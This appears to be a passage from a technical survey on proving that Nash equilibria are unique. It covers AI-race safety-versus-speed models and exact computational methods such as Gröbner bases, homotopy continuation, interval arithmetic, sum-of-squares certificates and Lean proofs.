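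The zero-effort equilibrium disappears for every r below 1. Against an idle rival, a player can win with a tiny amount of performance, and the rival's lack of safety no longer matters. But the player always prefers an even smaller amount, so there is no best response and no equilibrium with one idle player. For prices between 1/8 and 1, the game therefore has no equilibrium unless players randomise. If the solver settles on a point at one of these prices, it has found only a local optimum for each player.

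### Unequal players and other exponents

The two-player result extends to players with different productivity or prices, provided the exponents stay at 1, there are no disaster costs, and safety and performance are not linked. Risks are again independent.

1. The conditions for performance fix each player's winning probability qᵢ, which is proportional to Bᵢ/rᵢ.
2. Given these probabilities, each player's best safety level is an increasing, concave function of the rival's. Applying the two responses in turn gives another increasing, concave function, which has at most two fixed points.
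3. Neither player prefers to quit only if s₁ ≥ q₂/q₁ and s₂ ≥ q₁/q₂. Multiplying these gives s₁s₂ ≥ 1.
4. The slope of the combined response at a fixed point is 1/(4s₁s₂), which is then at most 1/4. A concave curve can cross the diagonal with a slope below 1 only once, so there is at most one positive equilibrium.

The exponents change how the solver behaves. Jensen and colleagues set α = β = 1/2 in the figure that illustrates their claim about prices. With two identical players, A = B = 1, and no disaster cost or link, the game has exactly one positive equilibrium for r below 1/4, with s = (4r)^(−1/3) − 1. At this equilibrium, each player's payoff is positive and the first-order conditions against the rival's strategy have only one solution, so each player's strategy is a global best response.

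Spending nothing is still an equilibrium, but a low start no longer always leads there. At r = 0.05, if both players start with safety and performance of 0.01, safety and performance rise to 0.07 and 0.03, then to 0.30 and 0.15, and settle at 0.71 and 0.66. Runs that start from equal, small amounts of safety and performance would therefore miss the zero-effort equilibrium. A high enough start still reaches it. If both players start with safety and performance of 10, each one's best response is to spend nothing, because competing against that much performance costs more than the prize is worth.

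These proofs do not cover the claims that depend on θ. When safety becomes harder as performance rises, the conditions for performance also contain each player's safety, so they no longer force identical players to make equal choices. Uniqueness also remains unproved for general exponents with unequal players, for more than two players, and for players who disagree about how hard safety is.

### Race models with analytical results

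*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an AI race in which labs choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. In a symmetric equilibrium, the reduction in hazard from one more month of delay equals a constant. If that reduction rises with the research share, there is at most one symmetric equilibrium, but there could still be equilibria in which labs choose different shares.

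Gan checks numerically whether a lab could gain by deviating from each reported solution, and states that these checks do not prove global uniqueness. The checks matter because, when the takeoff period lasts only nine months, the calibrated solution of the first-order condition is a minimum of each lab's payoff. When safety research is half as productive as in the baseline, the grid contains no symmetric equilibrium.

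Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, derive a formula for the safety that two states choose when neither knows its own capability. They describe this choice as the unique symmetric equilibrium, so they claim uniqueness only among profiles in which both states use the same strategy.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a game in which each player chooses how loosely to restrain a technology, and the loosest choice alone sets the probability of catastrophe. A player who is stricter than a rival can loosen up to the rival's level without adding risk, so in every equilibrium without randomisation all players choose the same level. Everyone choosing the loosest level is always an equilibrium. Polborn proves that it is the only one if the contest is decisive enough, meaning that a small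 advantage in strength greatly increases the chance of winning.

Otherwise there can be a continuum of equilibria. In Polborn's example, risk rises in proportion to looseness. If there are two players, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the decisiveness exponent is 3, then every common level of looseness with a catastrophe probability of at least 1/15 is an equilibrium. If the loosest level carries a 50% risk, it is the only equilibrium only when the exponent is at least 42. Polborn finds that adding competitors beyond two makes players more cautious, but this result concerns the safest equilibrium, on which he expects players to coordinate.

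Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the opposite effect. When firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. According to an account from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so. Comparisons like these need either a unique equilibrium or a rule for choosing among several.

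Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) prove that a dynamic race has a unique equilibrium for part of the parameter range. Two firms adjust their speed over time while a safety threshold advances at a fixed rate g, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm passes the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of the disaster risk if both firms race from the threshold.

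| Effective hazard | Racing at full speed | Strategy of mutual pacing |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | equilibrium | permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is impossible |
| between the two cutoffs | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| above (1 − g)α | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |

The table covers strategies that depend only on the current state, and it does not rule out other equilibria in any row. For low hazard, Fudenberg and Koh also prove a stronger result, allowing strategies to depend on the whole history. If the discount rate plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), firms that start level at the threshold race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one whose strategies remain an equilibrium after any history. Each firm can guarantee itself the payoff from mutual racing by racing whatever its rival does. Under these conditions, every other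 path gives the two firms less in total, so at least one of them would prefer to race.

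## Computations that amount to proof

A computation can prove that an equilibrium is unique if it accounts for every strategy profile, either by finding all solutions of the equilibrium conditions or by showing that no second equilibrium exists anywhere in the strategy space. It can do this even when the equilibrium has no formula. A search from many starting points does not prove uniqueness because it can miss an equilibrium.

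### A game with a threshold

Two players choose xᵢ ≥ 0, and player i receives

uᵢ = c xᵢ/(1 + xⱼ²) − xᵢ²/2,

where c is positive. The best response is c/(1 + xⱼ²), which falls as the other player does more. Its slope is steepest at xⱼ = 1/√3, where its absolute value is about 0.65c. The contraction test therefore proves uniqueness only for c below about 1.54. Rosen's test and the P-matrix condition stop at the same value.

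Write x and y for the two choices. At an equilibrium, x(1 + y²) = c and y(1 + x²) = c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(x − y)(1 − xy) = 0.

If x = y, then x + x³ = c, which has exactly one solution. If xy = 1, then x + 1/x = c, which has positive solutions only when c is at least 2. At c = 2 the solution is x = 1, which the first case also gives. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every c up to 2, and there are three equilibria for every c above 2.

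| c | Equilibria | Contraction test | Determinant of J at each equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (0.86, 0.86) | succeeds | 0.27 |
| 1.9 | (0.97, 0.97) | fails | 0.05 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | fails | 0 |
| 2.5 | (1.11, 1.11), (2, 0.5), (0.5, 2) | fails | −0.23, 0.36, 0.36 |

At c = 2 the equilibrium is unique but not regular, and any increase in c adds two more. At c = 2.01 the new equilibria are already at about (1.11, 0.90) and (0.90, 1.11). A modeller who solved the game exactly at c = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 would find one equilibrium each time and have no warning of the change.

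### Eliminating variables

The subtraction works because the two players are identical. For other polynomial equations, a *Gröbner basis* does the same job by a fixed procedure. It extends the elimination taught for linear equations: the computer combines the equations so that variables drop out one at a time, without losing or adding any solution. Under mild assumptions, a result called the Shape Lemma guarantees a very simple end product, as *Tackling multiplicity of equilibria with Gröbner bases* (2010) explains. One equation contains a single unknown, and the others give the remaining unknowns in terms of it. Here the result is

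x⁵ − cx⁴ + 2x³ − 2cx² + (1 + c²)x − c = 0,

y = c − x(c − x)(1 + x²)/c.

Every equilibrium now corresponds to a real root of the first equation. Sturm's method counts these roots exactly, using only arithmetic on fractions, so there is no rounding. It gives one root at c = 1.9 and three at c = 2.5. Kubler and Schmedders (2010), in *Competitive Equilibria in Semi-Algebraic Economies*, apply the same kind of reduction to market equilibria and note that the computation is exact whenever the model's parameters are fractions.

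Because c stays in the equation as a letter, the method also covers a whole range of parameters. The number of real roots can change only at a value of c where two roots merge, and there the polynomial's discriminant is zero. The discriminant is

−c⁴(c² − 4)³(27c² + 4),

which for positive c is zero only at c = 2. One count at c = 1 therefore proves uniqueness for every c below 2, and one count at c = 3 proves that there are three equilibria for every c above 2. The value 2 needs a separate check.

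The method requires polynomial equations, although a modeller can often clear fractions and replace a square root with a new variable. If players can choose zero, each possible set of active players needs its own system. The main limitation is that the intermediate polynomials grow quickly, so the method works only for rather small systems.

### Following every solution path

Judd, Renner and Schmedders (2012), in *Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies*, use a numerical method that handles larger systems. An *all-solutions homotopy* works as follows:

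1. Replace the equations with an easy system of the same degrees whose solutions are all known. For the game above this is x³ = 1 and y³ = 1, which has nine solutions if complex numbers count.
2. Deform the easy system gradually into the true one.
3. Follow each of the nine solutions as it moves. Each path either ends at a solution of the true system or runs off to infinity.
4. Discard the solutions that are not equilibria.

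In the game, five paths end at solutions and four diverge to infinity. Three of the five solutions are real when c = 2.5, but only one is real when c = 1.9.

The paths must run through the complex numbers because real solutions can meet and disappear. In an example from Judd and colleagues, z² − 1 is deformed directly into 5 − z², and halfway through the z² terms cancel, leaving no solution to follow. Multiplying the easy system by a random complex number of size 1 steers the paths around such points. With probability 1, no two paths then cross, none turns back, and every isolated solution of the true system lies at the end of at least one path, a guarantee that ordinary path-following lacks.

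Their main example has two firms that each sell to some loyal customers and compete on price for n others. With n = 2,700, solving the equations requires following 600 paths. In the first run, 268 of them failed numerically. A run with higher precision followed all 600; 538 went to infinity and 62 reached solutions. Of these solutions, 18 were real, and nine of those had positive prices. At four of the nine, each firm's price was a local maximum of its own profit.

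The last check was whether either firm could gain from a large change in price. At one of the four candidates, both firms charge 1.76 and earn 505, but either could earn 607 by charging 25.22 to its loyal customers. Two equilibria remained, in which one firm charges 2.17 and the other 25.16. This check matters in any game whose payoffs are not concave, because the equations express only first-order conditions.

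The same method found exactly one equilibrium in a dynamic model in which two firms' costs fall as they produce. Costs never rise, so Judd and colleagues could solve the model one state at a time, starting from the lowest costs.

The guarantee applies to exact paths. A computer follows them in small steps, and a step that is too long can jump to a neighbouring path and lose a solution. The computer also has to decide whether a tiny imaginary part is zero. In the game with c = 1.9999, two of the complex solutions have imaginary parts of only 0.01, and these shrink as c approaches 2. *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* gives a worked example of this difficulty, in which small numerical residuals lead only to a suspicion that certain roots are real.

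Certifying each endpoint afterwards removes part of the doubt. If a separate bound on the number of solutions is known, certification can remove the rest. For example, the game's equation in x has degree 5, so five certified distinct roots must be all of them. In the pricing game the general bound is 600, so 62 certified solutions would not rule out a 63rd.

These methods require polynomial equations. *Computing All Solutions to Polynomial Equations in Economics* (Kubler, Schmedders and Renner, 2014) states that no method can find all equilibria for every type of model, and describes polynomial systems as a notable exception.

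### Excluding regions with interval arithmetic

*Interval arithmetic* also works for functions that are not polynomials. The computer calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, rounding the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so the final range is certain to contain the true value for every input in the starting range. A single calculation can therefore rule out equilibria in an entire region.

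The contraction test fails for the game with c = 1.9. Let g(x) be player 1's best response to player 2's best response to x, so that x is part of an equilibrium exactly when g(x) = x. No best response exceeds 1.9, so the table splits the range from 0 to 1.9 into seven parts.

| x | g(x) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.41 | 0.412 to 0.522 | g(x) > x, so no equilibrium |
| 0.41 to 0.52 | 0.521 to 0.588 | g(x) > x, so no equilibrium |
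| 0.52 to 0.58 | 0.586 to 0.629 | g(x) > x, so no equilibrium |
| 0.58 to 1.42 | slope of g below 0.97 | at most one equilibrium |
| 1.42 to 1.50 | 1.360 to 1.417 | g(x) < x, so no equilibrium |
| 1.50 to 1.63 | 1.416 to 1.497 | g(x) < x, so no equilibrium |
| 1.63 to 1.90 | 1.496 to 1.625 | g(x) < x, so no equilibrium |

Dividing the middle part into 84 pieces of width 0.01 and bounding the slope of g on each piece gives the slope bound there. Together with the exclusions, this bound allows at most one equilibrium, and Debreu's theorem guarantees that one exists, so there is exactly one. In this game the exclusions only save work, because the slope of g is below 1 everywhere, which is Hogan's condition. They are essential in games where the slope exceeds 1 in places where no equilibrium can lie.

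With several unknowns, the *Krawczyk test* replaces the slope bound. It applies a version of Newton's method to a whole box of values at once. If the resulting box lies strictly inside the original, the original contains exactly one solution. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) uses the test to define three constants exactly, as the only solution of a polynomial system in a box that extends 10⁻³⁰ either side of its centre. This establishes uniqueness only within the box, and a proof of global uniqueness would also have to rule out solutions outside it.

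*Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) carries out both steps for a currency attack. Many small traders with private signals decide whether to attack a currency peg, while a large investor with a private signal can secretly pay to defend it. Without the investor, the model is a standard global game with a unique equilibrium. With the investor, each equilibrium in which all traders use the same cutoff corresponds to a zero of a function F(b), where b is between 0 and 1.

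For one set of parameters, Lukyanov and Yosifov use interval arithmetic to show that F changes sign in three narrow ranges, near b = 0.004, 0.044 and 0.081. They then cover the interval from 0 to 1 with seven pieces. On four pieces F has a fixed sign, and on the other three it strictly rises or strictly falls through one of the known zeros. The game therefore has exactly three equilibria in which all traders use the same cutoff. Further verified inequalities show that no trader could gain by using a different rule. Lukyanov and Yosifov note that the result does not cover equilibria in which traders use different strategies or rules other than a cutoff.

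The computation required rises steeply with the number of players. Dividing a range of 1.9 into pieces of width 0.01 gives 190 pieces for one unknown and about 250 billion boxes for five. Practical methods split only the boxes that they cannot yet discard. Kubica and Woźniak (2010) developed an interval method for games with continuous choices in *An Interval Method for Seeking the Nash Equilibria of Non-cooperative Games*. *A branch-and-bound algorithm for non-convex Nash equilibrium problems* gives a method for approximating the set of all ε-equilibria when payoffs need not be concave, and proves that the method terminates. Every exact equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium, so if the approximation covers the whole set and shrinks to one small region, the proof then needs only a local test on that region.

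### From one parameter value to a range

If the set of profiles is closed and bounded, a unique equilibrium that is regular stays unique after small enough changes in payoffs, as in Orzech and Rinard's ring game. But the proof does not show how large those changes can be. In the ring game, uniqueness holds only up to c = 2, which is 0.1 above c = 1.9 but 0.01 above c = 1.99. To obtain explicit limits, a modeller can also enter the parameter as an interval. If the exclusions and slope bounds hold for every c between 1.90 and 1.91, they prove uniqueness for all of those values, and a finite number of such intervals can cover a longer range.

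In the game, this works for any range of c that ends below 2. As c approaches 2, the largest slope of g approaches 1 and the pieces have to become ever smaller. At c = 2 the slope equals 1 at the equilibrium, so no calculation with rounding margins can succeed, although two lines of algebra settle this case.

Solving a game at a grid of parameter values proves nothing about the values in between. In the pricing game, Judd and colleagues found one equilibrium for n from 500 to 2,470, none from 2,471 to 2,480, and two from 2,481 to 3,020. A grid with steps of 100 would go from 2,400 to 2,500 and miss the range with no equilibrium.

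### Exact enumeration

In a two-player finite game, a computer can list every pair of *supports*, the sets of options that the players use with positive probability. For each pair, it solves the linear indifference conditions in exact fractions and checks that no unused option does better. If only one pair gives a solution, and that solution is a single point, the equilibrium is unique. The number of pairs grows from 225 when each player has four options to about a trillion when each has 20.

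With three or more players, the indifference conditions are polynomial equations. *A globally convergent algorithm to compute all Nash equilibria for n-person games* (2005) finds every equilibrium of a generic game by finding all solutions of these equations for each support. *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements* (Echenique, 2007) gives a fast algorithm that finds all pure-strategy equilibria of such games. Sagratella (2016) uses branching to find all pure-strategy equilibria when choices are discrete, without requiring strategic complements.

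Modellers sometimes round continuous choices to a grid so that they can use such methods, but even an exact list of the rounded game's equilibria may not match those of the original. If players in the game with c = 1.9 may choose only 0, 1 or 2, the best response to 0 is 2, the best response to 1 is 1, and the best response to 2 is 0. The rounded game therefore has three equilibria without randomisation, (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), while the original has one.

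### Certificates for the structural conditions

A computation can also prove that one of the structural conditions holds at every profile, so that the uniqueness theorem applies. For polynomials, the standard tool is a *sum of squares*. An expression that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and anyone can verify the equality by multiplying out the squares.

The best response in the game has slopes below 1 in absolute value if (1 + x²)² − 2cx is always positive. It can be written as

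(x² − 1/3)² + (8/3)(x − 3c/8)² + (8/9 − 3c²/8).

The first two terms are never negative, and the last is positive exactly when c is below 8/(3√3), about 1.54. For every such c, this proves that the best-response map is a contraction and that F is strongly monotone.

Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) automate the search for such expressions in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*. They consider games with polynomial payoffs and closed, bounded, convex strategy sets described by polynomial conditions. F is monotone exactly when z·J(x)z, a polynomial in x and z, is nonnegative for every profile x and every change z. Deciding whether this holds is NP-hard, even for payoffs of degree 3 in a player's own choice.

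Their method looks for certificates of limited degree, which a standard kind of convex optimisation can find in polynomial time. Each level of the method allows a higher degree than the last and gives a bound on how far F is from being monotone. The bounds never get worse as the level rises, and they converge to the true value. If J + Jᵀ is positive definite at every profile, some finite level proves it, and all monotone games of a given degree meet this condition except for a set of measure zero. However, the required level may be too high to compute. For polynomials of degree 4 or 6, current software handles roughly a dozen variables at most. Leon and colleagues certified a two-player game with payoffs of degree 4 in about 0.05 seconds.

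Their programs also find the nearest game that has a certificate. In a degree-5 example, that game differed from the original in five of the ten coefficients in player 1's payoff, by 49 each, where the largest original coefficient was 89. When the change is that large, uniqueness in the altered game is little evidence of uniqueness in the original.

Optimisation software rounds its numbers, so its output is not strictly a proof until someone converts it to exact fractions and checks the identity. That is usually possible when the certificate has some slack. A failed search for a certificate proves nothing about the equilibria. Between 1.54 and 2, for example, F isn't monotone, so the game has no certificate of monotonicity, yet its equilibrium is unique.

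### Machine-checked proofs

A *proof assistant* is software in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small trusted program checks every step. Lean and Isabelle are widely used examples. Checking a result is much easier than finding it, so untrusted software can do the search. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a Python program proposes equilibria for a competitive trading card game, and Lean verifies them using exact fractions. Uniqueness proofs could work the same way, since Lean could check a list of excluded boxes or a sum of squares regardless of how a computer found it.

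So far, formal proofs in game theory mostly concern existence:

- Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL*, proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, with help from OpenAI's Codex.
- Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, proved the same theorem in 4,768 lines, starting from a combinatorial counting argument.
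- Reservoir's *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, a library of formal proofs, also includes dominance solvability and an exact description of the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. It excludes games in which players choose from a continuum, so it cannot yet state Rosen's theorem.
- *Optimal Play in Caverna* has a formal proof that a model of a two-player board game has only one equilibrium without randomisation, though its author describes it as a hobby project.

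Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of Rosen's uniqueness theorem. The reason is probably lack of attention rather than difficulty, since the uniqueness half of Rosen's proof takes only four short steps.

AI has also made formalisation much cheaper. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library in which language models formalised 20 papers in economics and computation, including 14 of Garg's own. Formalising one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. Lean guarantees that each proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot confirm that this statement is the one the paper intended. Garg reports that most errors are mismatches of this kind. Each formalised paper therefore has a short file containing only the definitions and theorems, which a person can check without reading the proofs.

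For equilibrium claims, that file would have to define the payoffs, the set of allowed choices and the kind of equilibrium. In the square-root game, Lean would accept a proof that (1, 1) is the only equilibrium if the definition allowed only positive choices, and would reject any such proof if it allowed zero. The modeller must still decide which definition matches the model, but every reader can see which one was used.

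AI systems also help with proofs that people check by hand. For *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026), ChatGPT-6 Astra corrected a step of an existence proof, and Orzech and Rinard then verified all the proofs themselves.

Without such checks, a confident argument is weak evidence. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on the same problem in economic theory in three ways: alone, against a second model told to refute it, and as a team of agents with a reviewer. The adversarial pair caught three of its own false claims. The model working alone produced the most polished output, which was also the least verified, with no numerical check or second opinion.
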